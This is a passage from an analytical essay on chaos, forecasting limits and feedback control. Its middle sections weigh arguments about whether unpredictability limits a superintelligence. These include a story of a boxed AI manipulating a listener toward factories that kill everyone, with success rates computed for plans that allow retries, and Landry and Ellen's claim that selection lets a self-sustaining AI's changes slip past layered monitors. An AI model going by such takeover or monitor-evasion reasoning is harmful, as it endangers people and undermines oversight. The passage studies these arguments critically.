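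In one study, researchers trained twelve networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. The data came from Lorenz 96, a simplified system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The network with the coarsest data was trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times. It forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect, but their Lyapunov exponent in this network was only about an eighth of its true value. The network trained on complete data did show something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

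Pangu-Weather gave a similar result. It has four separate networks, which move the forecast forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. Tiny errors grew slowly in the 24-hour network, while in the 1-hour network they grew much as they do in physics-based models. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 experiment, because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day and each run adds its own error.

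Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict past weather from later conditions. Its predictions were useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward-predicting counterpart. This is surprising because friction and mixing erase differences as time goes forward, so small errors become huge almost immediately when the physical equations are run backwards. Apparently the networks learn a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

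If that is right, a learned model is a poor tool for estimating the ultimate limit, because tiny errors would grow too slowly in it. In their earlier paper, Vonich and Hakim had suggested instead that small errors may have little effect on large weather patterns in the real atmosphere too, in which case the networks are not missing anything important. This dispute doesn't affect the networks' ordinary forecast scores, which measure how closely the forecasts matched the actual weather.

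Some newer learned models produce an ensemble of forecasts. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of them (NeuralGCM-ENS, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and GenCast) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. For patterns about 4,000 kilometres across, the spread between forecasts grew realistically in all four. For patterns of about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM-ENS began with less than a tenth of the spread in ECMWF's ensemble, and its spread stayed smaller throughout.

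Chen and colleagues conclude that learned models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. Their evidence comes mostly from NeuralGCM-ENS, because the spread in the other three models was already near its maximum at 400 kilometres and could not grow rapidly. The study also used only one starting date, in June 2021.

### Flames, pendulums and planets

Researchers often measure forecasts in Lyapunov times instead of days so that they can compare systems that change at different speeds. In 2018 Jaideep Pathak and colleagues reported that a simple kind of neural network could forecast a simulated flame front for about eight Lyapunov times without being given the governing equations. William Gilpin tested many methods on 135 simulated chaotic systems and in 2023 reported accurate forecasts for up to two dozen Lyapunov times.

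These results depend on very clean data, because an error grows about 3,000-fold in eight Lyapunov times and about 26 billion-fold in twenty-four. Forecasts that long need a more precise starting state than weather stations can measure, though a simulation can supply one.

Chaos also makes it harder to train a forecasting network. Engineers can train a network to predict only the next step, or to match many successive steps. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proves under idealised conditions that training on long stretches also gives good short forecasts, whereas training on short stretches gives worse long ones. But in a chaotic system, the effect of a small change in the network's parameters grows exponentially with the length of the stretch, which makes it hard to identify the changes that improve the forecast. In the paper's experiments,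 the growth was exponential for Lorenz's 1963 equations and a double pendulum, but only linear for a simulated food web, which is also chaotic.

The solar system is also chaotic, but errors grow so slowly that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that the Lyapunov time of the inner planets is about five million years. He estimated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years, and to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years.

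Beyond that, astronomers can only give probabilities. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran about 2,500 simulations of the next five billion years, in which Mercury's starting position differed by less than a millimetre from one run to the next. In about 1 per cent of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could collide with Venus or fall into the Sun.

### Human affairs

Nobody has equations for politics or family life that compare with those for the weather or the planets, so we rely much more on forecasters' track records to judge how predictable they are. Beginning in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance for predictions about five years ahead.

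Accuracy declines faster for some subjects than for others. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported how well experts had forecast events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but had no such advantage in predicting changes to national borders.

AI systems now compete with people in public forecasting tournaments. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants. AI has improved a great deal since then, so that result is a poor guide to how such systems compare with people now. Most tournament questions have an answer within weeks or months, so even a win would be weak evidence that a system could forecast the next decade.

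Economists have had some success with longer forecasts by predicting averages. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 records of quantities such as economic growth, inflation and interest rates, covering up to 18 countries and about 150 years. They applied simple statistical models to the first 48 years of each record to calculate ranges meant to have a 68 per cent chance of containing the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. They then moved the starting point forward a year at a time and counted how often the ranges contained the actual average.

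For quantities that tend to return to a normal level, such as economic growth, a model that predicts each year from the one before did reasonably well. Half of its success rates across records were between 61 and 80 per cent for 10-year averages, and between 53 and 78 per cent for 25-year averages. For quantities that drift, such as interest rates, the best model treated future changes as random. No model had about the right success rate over 50 years.

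These are modest forecasts. A range can contain the outcome 68 per cent of the time because it is very wide, and a 25-year average doesn't show when the next recession will come. The failure at 50 years is also hard to interpret. After a model has used the first 48 years of a record, the rest covers only about two separate 50-year periods, so one world war or one long boom can decide the result.

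Individual lives have proved harder to predict than national averages. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as a child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They used data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine. The best entries were barely better than a simple formula with four variables, and explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes.

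This result does not show that family life is chaotic. The score may be low because the researchers failed to measure something important or because the outcomes depend on events after age nine, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

People could create chaos just by adapting to each other. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer showed this in 2002 with a mathematical model of rock-paper-scissors. Two players repeat the game, and each gradually shifts toward the moves that have been paying off. In one version, a tie gives one player a small gain at the other's expense. The players' habits can then keep changing chaotically, even though the learning rule contains no randomness. Farmer and Tobias Galla later found that chaos was common in games with many possible moves when the players were strongly opposed and had long memories. Real people may not follow such simple rules,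 so these models show that learning can make behaviour unpredictable, but not how often it does.

### What a track record can show

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines predictability as the upper limit of forecast accuracy. A forecasting track record puts a lower bound on that limit. Useful ten-day forecasts, for example, show that the weather is predictable for at least ten days. If the forecasts fail on day eleven, the weather may be unpredictable that far ahead, or the forecasters may need better data or a better method.

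People estimating what is possible have sometimes confused the limits of one method with the limits of prediction itself. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10^30 years of data. That estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Neural networks, which use the records differently, learned to forecast the weather from forty years of data.

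A forecast counts toward the lower bound on how far ahead weather can be predicted only if it was made without observations of the weather being forecast. This rule includes Pangu-Weather's 9.3 days and excludes the 27.5 days that Vonich and Hakim achieved. Experiments like those of Zhang and colleagues try to find the upper limit directly, but they measure the limit of a model rather than of the atmosphere.

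Xu and colleagues point out that the gap between how well a system is predicted now and the upper limit is useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for better forecasts. Weather forecasts now reach about ten days and the limit is about two weeks, which suggests that better instruments and models could still add four or five days. Nobody knows the limit for predictions about the children in the Fragile Families Challenge, so nobody can say how much a better survey would help.

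## The view that unpredictability limits every controller

Weather forecasts lose their value within about two weeks, and the experts Tetlock studied did little better than chance when forecasting about five years ahead. Some writers on AI infer that there is a matching limit on what anyone can achieve, however intelligent. They disagree about whether the limit comes from the chaotic parts of the world, the length of the time horizon, or something inside the controller itself.

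### Ceilings on skill

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could calculate the whole future. In a world like that, more intelligence would always bring more power. Heninger and Johnson argue that even this intelligence would have to start from imperfect measurements, and that chaos would magnify the errors. They define "superintelligence" as something with unlimited thinking ability that still obeys the laws of physics, so any limit on it applies to people too.

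They conclude that a chaotic system "offers diminishing returns to intelligence". The horizon formula supports this conclusion, because each tenfold cut in the starting error extends the forecast by only the same amount of time.

Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) applies this to three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a machine can't do much better than a person. Chess left a lot of room to improve on human play, and computers have played it better than the best human since 1997. But if a pinball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, no player, not even a superintelligence, can plan the next move.

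Heninger and Johnson open the same work with a kind of story people tell about AI, in which a superintelligence locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with the AI having the factories it needs to kill everyone. They reply that some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic, and the plan will fail there. They admit that they know the story only from conversation and that few people's worries about AI depend on it. They think chaos matters more to arguments about how far AI could surpass people and whether a computer could emulate a human brain.

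The objection seems right about this plan. Suppose the plan has thirty links and each works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, which is a very generous figure for a link that depends on a stranger's mood. If the AI can't intervene after its opening remark, the plan works about 21 per cent of the time. If it can notice each failure and try that link once more, the plan works about 93 per cent of the time. The objection is therefore strong against an AI that speaks once and waits, but much weaker against one that can keep talking. A competent planner would also look for a plan that didn't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

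A controller's predictions are most likely to fail with people. According to AI Impacts, chaos in networks of neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. Even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original almost immediately in whatever the chaos affects, so a superintelligence could not choose its words by testing them on an exact simulation of its listener. Heninger and Johnson suspect that rules of thumb about how people behave might predict them better than such a simulation, just as climate averages do better than a weather model a month ahead.

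Heninger and Johnson allow that some behaviour may be predictable, because the relevant part of the brain may not be behaving chaotically at the time, or the chaos may have steady statistics. Both exceptions matter for manipulation. Steady statistics are enough for a swindler who writes to ten thousand people, since he only needs to know that about one in a thousand will reply, not which ones. The argument is a problem for schemes that need one particular person to do one particular thing. Heninger and Johnson give the example of acausal trade, a proposed kind of bargain between parties who never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other will do.

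### Avoiding the chaotic parts

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who often covers AI, objected that the calculation in the pinball argument describes a ball that no player is controlling. Branwen asked what would change if the forecast failed after thirteen bounces, or 1,200, instead of twelve. Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion about skill, which suggests that the conclusion didn't depend on the number. Expert players score by keeping the ball out of the chaotic regions, and Branwen argued that they could keep doing this until they were too tired to play.

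Heninger had already said much the same about experts, who he says aim for ramps that score well and return the ball to the flippers. AI Impacts also grants that an AI could beat human players by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. So the two sides agree about how people play pinball. They disagree about why it matters that experts avoid the parts of the table where they can't predict the ball. Heninger takes this caution as evidence of a limit, because the experts have to give up those parts, while Branwen thinks giving them up is what skill consists of.

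Which reading is better depends on whether the player can reach the goal by a predictable route. In pinball the ramps are worth a lot of points, so a player loses few points by avoiding the bumpers. If only the bumpers scored, Heninger would be right, and the best player in the world would do only a little better than a lucky beginner. Branwen describes the opposite extreme, in which one button leads to total chaos and another gives the largest possible reward. The best policy is to press the second button every time, which requires no knowledge of the chaos.

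A system's unpredictability does not by itself mean that nobody can do well in it. In Go, for example, a program watching two professionals often can't predict who will win, yet it can beat both of them.

One of the other side's better arguments also comes from Go. A commenter on Heninger's essay pointed out that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Intelligence can't make up for every disadvantage in resources, and the commenter thought the same would hold for an AI that lacked laboratories and data. That is true, but it has little to do with chaos. It is also little comfort if, as another commenter replied, people are giving AI systems as many resources as they can.

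Another objection is that the argument would rule out human planning too. Human planners live among the same chaotic systems and must work through the same unpredictable people. Yet in 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. Nobody could have forecast who would catch the disease or where. The campaign's workers looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them.

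Heninger and Johnson can accept most of this, because they claim only that there are limits on both people and machines, not that superintelligence is impossible or that planning is useless. But it also matters how far below those limits people are now, and chaos theory doesn't establish that for most of the things we care about. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. The past few decades of weather forecasting suggest that they haven't, even though weather is the standard example of chaos.

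A superintelligence could also have a large advantage without predicting anything that people can't. One critic imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually able people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. It would be no better than anyone else at predicting next month's weather.

Heninger and Johnson concede much to their critics in their conclusion. They say that it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant to their goals, and that a controller can sometimes choose which pattern of chaotic motion will occur. AI Impacts adds that any intelligent designer has a reason to make the world less chaotic, because planning is easier in a predictable world. If so, a limit that holds now may not hold after a powerful controller has rebuilt part of the world. For example, an engineer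 can put up a fence to stop a boulder whose path down a mountain no one can predict.

### Whether distant goals reward intelligence less

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument about time horizons in 2022. As AI Impacts recounts it, they claimed that skill at processing information matters a great deal for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is still possible, but less for long-term goals, where even the best planner has to rely on rules of thumb.

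Barak and Edelman concluded that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. If they are right, people may be safer than they seem. For example, an AI that ran a company might do no better than a human chief executive who used AI advisers for short-term work.

Barak and Edelman cited evidence from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers, judges, economists and political scientists had higher average cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They considered the second group's jobs to have longer time horizons, and inferred that intelligence matters less in them.

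Heninger and Johnson think this argument has some merit but dispute the inference. Chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence. If people with a lot of one tend to have somewhat less of the other, or if firms accept a little less intelligence to get more charisma, the Swedish pattern would appear even if prediction horizons had no effect.

The averages also partly reflect how each profession recruits, since universities admit medical students largely on their school results, while voters choose politicians for many other reasons. A better test would compare how much, if at all, the cleverest chief executives outperform their peers with how much the cleverest doctors outperform theirs. The jobs also don't sort neatly by time horizon. An economist may advise on pensions fifty years ahead, while a mayor may be thinking about the next election. And the differences between Swedish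 professionals are tiny compared with the difference the argument is meant to address.

Heninger and Johnson also suggest two corrections. They say a horizon in years is the wrong measure, because some systems become unpredictable much sooner than others. Astronomers can plan to watch an eclipse a century from now, while a pinball player can't plan a minute of free bouncing. They also say that each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit in a chaotic system, although the skill needed to do as well as possible doesn't have to be lower, because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult.

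With these corrections the claim is plausible, but it no longer supports the conclusion that people could keep up. A small advantage can still decide a contest if it applies many times. Someone who wins 52 per cent of even bets will almost certainly be ahead after ten thousand of them. A company makes thousands of decisions about prices and hiring, so a slight advantage could add up. But it may decide only once in a generation whether to enter a new industry, and luck could easily outweigh a small difference in judgement in that decision. Heninger and Johnson themselves think it unlikely that people with specialised AI could compete, partly because people are bad at many predictable tasks.

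### A machine that has to control itself

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen are much more pessimistic. They argue that a self-sustaining AI could not control its own effects, even if it began with good intentions and had no human opponents. They call the argument substrate-needs convergence because a machine's material, or substrate, has different needs from a living body. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, restricts it to AI systems that could form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem. It holds that making such a system compatible with life is impossible in principle, so the only safe course is not to build one.

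To stay harmless, the AI would have to sense its effects on the world, model them, simulate their consequences, compare those with its goals, and act to correct them. Suppose its factories release a new chemical. If no sensor detects the chemical, or the AI's model leaves out the insects that absorb it, the harm goes uncorrected. Because the world is more complex than the AI, it will always miss some effects. Landry and Ellen argue that these missed effects would not cancel out. Some would happen to help the AI's parts survive and multiply, and those would become more common, as useful mutations do in living things.

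Will Petillo sets out the argument in nine numbered steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* ("alignment" means giving an AI the goals that people want it to have). In simpler words, they are:

1. No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment.
2. A machine that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of its new parts will therefore favour growth more than it intended.
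4. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the machine's original goals.
5. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
6. Growth therefore gradually becomes a goal of the whole machine.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines have the advantage over living things.
9. The machine therefore eventually destroys all life as a side effect, whatever goals it started with.

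Critics have attacked several of these steps, but both sides treat the fifth as decisive. The first two are hard to deny, and Petillo uses cancer as an analogy for the third and fourth. The immune system destroys most cells that start to multiply out of control, but a few escape, and one can be enough to kill the patient. Whether an AI would do better than an immune system depends on the fifth step.

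Petillo presents the argument as plausible but unproven, and supports this step with an intuition rather than a proof. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the motions of its molecules average out, while the paths of three bodies that attract one another are hard to predict because small errors grow. If the AI's effects on the world resemble the three bodies more than the gas, its simulations and corrections will both go wrong.

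This shows that the AI would have trouble forecasting its effects, but the fifth step is about control. In the doubling system, errors also grow exponentially, but we can calculate both the control required and the control available, and either can be larger. Suppose the disturbance is never larger than 0.1 and the controller can push with a force of up to 0.2. If x starts on target, the controller can keep it within 0.1 of the target forever by measuring it at each step and pushing back. If the strongest push is only 0.19, a long enough run of the largest disturbances in one direction carries x away without limit. Landry and Ellen need to show that every self-sustaining AI requires more control than it has, and Petillo's version gives no way to calculate either quantity.

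Critics point out that engineers already run very complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a more intelligent engineer should do better. Defenders reply that errors still get in wherever nobody thought to look, and they cite Boeing as an example. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight because workers had left out the bolts, even though two fatal crashes had already brought the company under closer scrutiny. But the crew could still respond, so the missed error did not set off a growing series of others, and the aircraft landed with no deaths.

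Ellen's better answer is that selection would work against the safeguards. A monitor removes the dangerous changes it can detect and leaves the rest to spread, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria. One critic proposes many layers of monitors that also check each other. If five monitors each independently miss one dangerous change in ten, all five miss the same change only once in 100,000 cases. But changes that exploit a blind spot common to all five would get through every time, and selection would favour them.

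But selection also needs variation, and a computer can check that a copy matches the original exactly. Ellen grants that this error correction works very well, but replies that a learning AI would keep changing its own code, so there would be no fixed original to check against. The danger then depends on how much the AI lets itself change. If it found the argument convincing, it could learn more slowly, stop modifying itself or shut down. Petillo responds that someone else would then build a less cautious AI and the cautious one would become irrelevant. He may be right, but this is a claim about competition between developers and doesn't show a limit on every controller.

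### Which predictions the argument needs

In an exchange below Petillo's post, a critic argued that an AI would be worth having if it left people better off than they would be without it, even if it couldn't predict the future perfectly. The critic compared it to a guardian angel that sometimes made mistakes but was still useful, and suggested that the AI could test its safeguards in 10,000 simulations, help humanity for twenty years and then destroy itself.

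A defender of the theory replied that the words "100 per cent" made it a straw man. He agreed that predicting some important things reasonably well would be enough. But he claimed that a few critical things can't be predicted even roughly, above all whether the AI's own existence will lead to the near-extinction of humanity over the next few centuries.

This version avoids the critic's objection, but it is harder to support. Chaos makes many details unpredictable but leaves some large, slow quantities predictable. Jupiter's orbit, for example, is predictable even though asteroids around it move erratically. So the defender has to show that the fate of humanity is one of the unpredictable details. The AI also wouldn't need to forecast the next few centuries if it could notice each harmful change in time to reverse it.

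The defender relied on a mathematical result to fill the gap. He said that no program can determine, even approximately, whether another arbitrary program has a given property, and that safety is such a property. He had in mind *Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

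For example, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "boom". Given any program P, we can write a new one that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints "boom" if P finishes. The new program prints "boom" exactly when P stops, so a checker that worked on every program could tell us whether P stops. Turing proved that no general method can do this for all programs.

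Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for *every* program, but it's still possible to prove things about a particular one. For example, anyone who reads the program in a simple thermostat can see that it will never print "boom". The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A cautious engineer can use one by running only the programs it approves.

Engineers can also write a program and its proof together. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The core has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly twenty person-years. The team didn't need a method that works for all programs, because it had designed this one so that a proof would be possible.

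The defender replied that an AI that learns is the general case, because nobody can foresee what it will learn. But a learning program is still one particular program, and its designers can restrict how it changes. For example, they could let it install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version keeps some required property. It would then reject many harmless improvements that it couldn't prove harmless. That might make it slow or uncompetitive, but Rice's theorem does not rule out such a design.

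The theorem also doesn't cover approximate answers or deadlines, though the defender's wording suggested it did. As with Moore's particle, anyone can learn what a program does in its first thousand steps by following them. A weaker version of his point still holds, because for some programs there may be no quicker way to find out, and a simulation would then give warning only if it ran faster than the original.

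If Rice's theorem prevented anyone from establishing what a self-sustaining AI would do, it would also undermine Landry and Ellen's claim to know that every such AI ends in disaster. They could reply that their proof covers a whole class of machines and doesn't require checking each one. The theorem allows such a proof, but it also allows a proof that a different class of machines is safe.

Proving an AI safe is still far harder than proving seL4 correct. The seL4 team had an exact specification and could assume that the hardware worked. Nobody has written an exact specification of "does not harm humanity", and it would have to describe the world outside the computer as well as the program. A large neural network also consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote with a proof in mind. Rice's theorem does not show that these problems are insoluble, though they may be.

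## The view that feedback makes long forecasts unnecessary

Control engineers deal with unpredictable systems mostly by measuring often and correcting early. A person balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will be leaning in a minute, but doesn't need to, because the hand will have moved dozens of times by then. Someone who holds this view can accept everything chaos theory implies about forecasting and still deny that a controller needs long forecasts.

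We start with the doubling system, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), because we can calculate exactly what the corrections achieve and what they require.

### A fixed plan and a corrected one

In the earlier comparison, the open-loop plan started from the exact state and still drifted off target, because every disturbance doubled at each later step. If disturbances of size e all push the same way, such a plan misses after t steps by

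e + 2e + 4e + ... + 2^(t−1) × e = (2^t − 1) × e

With e = 0.1, the plan can miss by 102 after ten steps and by about 105,000 after twenty. A smarter planner would do no better, because this plan was already the best available at the start.

The feedback controller measures x at every step, with an error no larger than m, and applies −2 times the reading. This cancels the doubling and leaves only twice the measurement error plus the latest disturbance:

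size of x(t+1) ≤ 2m + e

If m is 0.05 and e is 0.1, x stays within 0.2 of the target forever. Old disturbances don't build up, because each new reading includes their effects.

This controller forecasts only one step ahead, and it still works when that forecast is quite inaccurate. Suppose the controller uses an incorrect growth factor of 1.5 for x and so applies −1.5x. Half of x is then left over at each step, and with perfect measurements x stays within 0.2 of the target instead of 0.1. Any assumed factor between 1 and 3 keeps x within some bound. The same error in a ten-step forecast would make the predicted value about 18 times too small.

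### What feedback costs in information

How good do the measurements have to be? Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in a range of width W, and its sensor can send one of M different messages at each step. The sensor does best by dividing the range into M equal parts and reporting which part contains x. Doubling and the next disturbance then turn the width into

2W/M + 2e

With two messages, such as "left" and "right", the new width is W + 2e, so the uncertainty grows at every step and the controller eventually loses x. With three messages the width settles at 6e, which keeps x within 3e of the target. Each additional message helps less than the one before, as the table shows for e = 0.1.

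| Messages available at each step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error the controller can guarantee | no limit | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.1 |

In general, a system with growth factor a needs one message more than the whole-number part of a. Researchers had known this for some time for disturbances of limited size. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove that the same number is enough when disturbances are random and have no upper limit. That case is harder because a large enough disturbance will eventually push x outside any range the controller has assumed.

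Their solution for growth factors below 2 uses a single yes-or-no signal at each step. Most of the time, the signal shows which side of the target x is on. Every so often, it shows instead whether x is still inside the expected range. If x is outside, the controller stops pushing and tests larger and larger ranges until it finds x, then starts narrowing the range again. Kostina and colleagues note that many realistic systems have growth factors between 1 and 2. A broom's growth factor is also in this range if someone looks at it often enough, so knowing only whether it leans left or right can be enough to keep it up.

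The general result is the *data-rate theorem*. If a quantity grows by a factor of a each step without control, the controller must receive more than log₂(a) bits per step on average to keep it bounded. According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), the first proofs covered a single quantity. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter extended the theorem to systems with several quantities, and Girish Nair and Robin Evans extended it to disturbances of unlimited size. Only the growing directions add to the requirement, so a system with growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than about 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step.

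The doubling system requires just over one bit per step, but a controller that receives barely that much performs very badly. If the sensor sends one of 1,025 messages every ten steps, the rate is only about a ten-thousandth of a bit per step above the minimum, and the controller can guarantee only that x stays within about a million times e.

The quantity log₂(a) is the rate at which errors grow, in bits, so it also determines how soon a forecast fails. Forecasting the logistic map for a thousand steps at r = 4 requires knowing the starting population to about 300 decimal places, or about 1,000 bits. Controlling a system that doubles its errors for a thousand steps also takes a little over 1,000 bits, but the controller can collect them one or two at a time, with an instrument that only has to distinguish three positions. Almost any instrument can make a thousand measurements that crude,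 but none could measure anything to 300 decimal places. This is probably the best argument for the feedback view.

The rate needed to control a nonlinear system depends on where the controller has to hold it. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts that Nair and colleagues calculated the rate needed to hold such a system at an equilibrium, and that this rate depends only on the growth factors close to the equilibrium. The same paper warns that holding a nonlinear system near a point and bringing it there from far away are fundamentally different problems. For a linear system, the same answer applies to both problems.

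Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd looked at the matter from the other side and asked how much a bit of measurement can buy. They measured success by the fall in the system's *entropy*, which is the average number of bits someone would need to specify its state. Their theorem, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, is

fall in entropy with feedback ≤ largest fall without feedback + information measured

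The last term, the *mutual information* between the measurement and the state, is how much the measurement reduces uncertainty about the state. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the bound for a single round of measuring and acting.

A lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a button switches it from one to the other. Pressing the button without looking leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who looks first gains one bit of information and can make sure the lamp ends up off by pressing only if it is on. If poor eyesight makes the person wrong one time in ten, looking gives only 0.53 bits, and even the best choice leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A lamp with a separate "off" button can be turned off without looking, which is why the bound includes what the controller could do blind. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* takes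 this blind term as the best possible over all starting distributions, so a controller facing one particular distribution may fall short of the bound.

The theorem limits how far a controller can narrow down the state, but a narrow range can still exclude the intended state. For example, a person who confused "on" with "off" would reliably leave a lamp in the wrong state.

### Nudging a chaotic system into order

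Controlling a chaotic system is much harder than holding a broom upright. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) describes an old disagreement about whether it is possible. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann predicted, "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." The physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake in lectures in 1985. He thought chaotic motion was uncontrollable because a small push only leads to another chaotic motion.

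Five years later, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that Dyson was wrong. The irregular motion of a chaotic system usually contains infinitely many regular motions, such as fixed points and repeating cycles. The system never settles into any of them because they are all unstable, but it keeps passing close to them. In their method, a controller waits for a close approach and then uses small pushes to keep the system close to that regular motion.

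Suppose a population follows the logistic map at r = 3.9, and a manager can adjust r slightly each year, for example by changing the food supply.

1. Find the fixed point. It is 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744. A population of exactly that size would stay there for ever.
2. Find how fast the population leaves it. The slope of the map at the fixed point is 2 − r = −1.9, so a small deviation almost doubles each year and changes sign.
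3. Find how much a change in r moves next year's population. Near the fixed point the effect is x(1 − x), or about 0.19, times the change.
4. Let the population vary freely until it comes close to the fixed point.
5. Then change r by just enough to cancel next year's deviation. This is 1.9/0.19, or about 10, times the present deviation.
6. Measure again the next year and repeat.

If the population comes within 0.01 of the fixed point, the correction is about 0.1, less than 3 per cent of r. The table compares what happens with and without control.

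| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population without control | 0.7536 | 0.7242 | 0.7790 | 0.6715 | 0.8603 |
| Population with control | 0.7536 | 0.7427 | 0.7436 | 0.7436 | 0.7436 |
| Change in r | +0.0997 | −0.0088 | −0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

The first correction leaves some error because it approximates the curve with a straight line, but the second removes nearly all of that error. After that, the manager has little to do but monitor the population. The calculation predicts only one year ahead and uses only two facts about the population's dynamics, both about a single point.

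The manager may have to wait a long time for the population to come close enough to its fixed point to start making corrections. At r = 4, where the frequencies can be calculated exactly, the population spends about one year in 68 within 0.01 of that point and about one year in 6,800 within 0.0001. Larger corrections would shorten the wait by letting the manager start from further away.

Dubé and Després tried the method in a simulation at r = 3.8, changing r by at most 0.1 per cent. Their controller held the population at the fixed point for 2,000 steps, then in cycles of two, four, five and seven steps for 2,000 steps each. Between these stretches, it left r alone until the chaos brought the population near the next cycle. A non-chaotic system would be less flexible, because it would settle into one pattern and need large pushes to leave it.

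Systems with more than one variable usually approach the cycle on their own in some directions and leave it in others. Similarly, a ball on a saddle rolls towards the middle along the horse's back and away from it down the sides. The controller only has to correct motion in the directions that lead away from the cycle. The method doesn't need equations either, because an experimenter can estimate the necessary slopes from a record of the system's behaviour, and in the simplest version can just adjust the strength of the correction until it works. William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano controlled a vibrating magnetic ribbon in 1990, and by 1994 other groups had done the same with lasers, chemical reactions and convection in a fluid.

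The method does not always work. In one simulation, Dubé and Després used two versions of it on the same chaotic flow, observing the flow only when one of its three variables peaked. A version that took account of the controller's previous push held the system in a regular cycle for 5,000 peaks. When they switched to a version that ignored the previous push, the system soon left the cycle. They also warn that noise can break the control, that the wait may be too long and that the system may drift while the controller still uses old measurements. They report that early euphoria about controlling the brain had given way to "a healthy skepticism", because living systems are noisy and may not be chaotic in the strict sense.

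Long cycles are typically more unstable than short ones, so a controller has to make stronger corrections to keep a system on them. *Controlling Chaos Faster*, by Bick, Kolodziejski and Timme, examines this problem for a method that compares the present state with a forecast one full cycle ahead. The stronger corrections also slow the motion that would have brought the system closer to the cycle, so it takes longer to settle. In the paper's example, the slowdown was roughly exponential in the length of the cycle. This matters for a robot that moves by following such cycles, because it can't react to an obstacle until it has settled into a new cycle.

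Bick and colleagues found that the controller can stabilize the system faster by switching off now and then. Suppose that over one cycle a deviation grows ninefold and changes sign in the unstable direction, but shrinks to a tenth in the stable direction. A correction of the right strength cancels the unstable part at once, but it also interferes with the natural shrinking, so the stable part falls by only 9 per cent. If the controller then leaves the system alone for one cycle, the stable part falls by 90 per cent, and the next correction can cancel any deviation that has grown in the unstable direction.

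### Using sensitivity to steer

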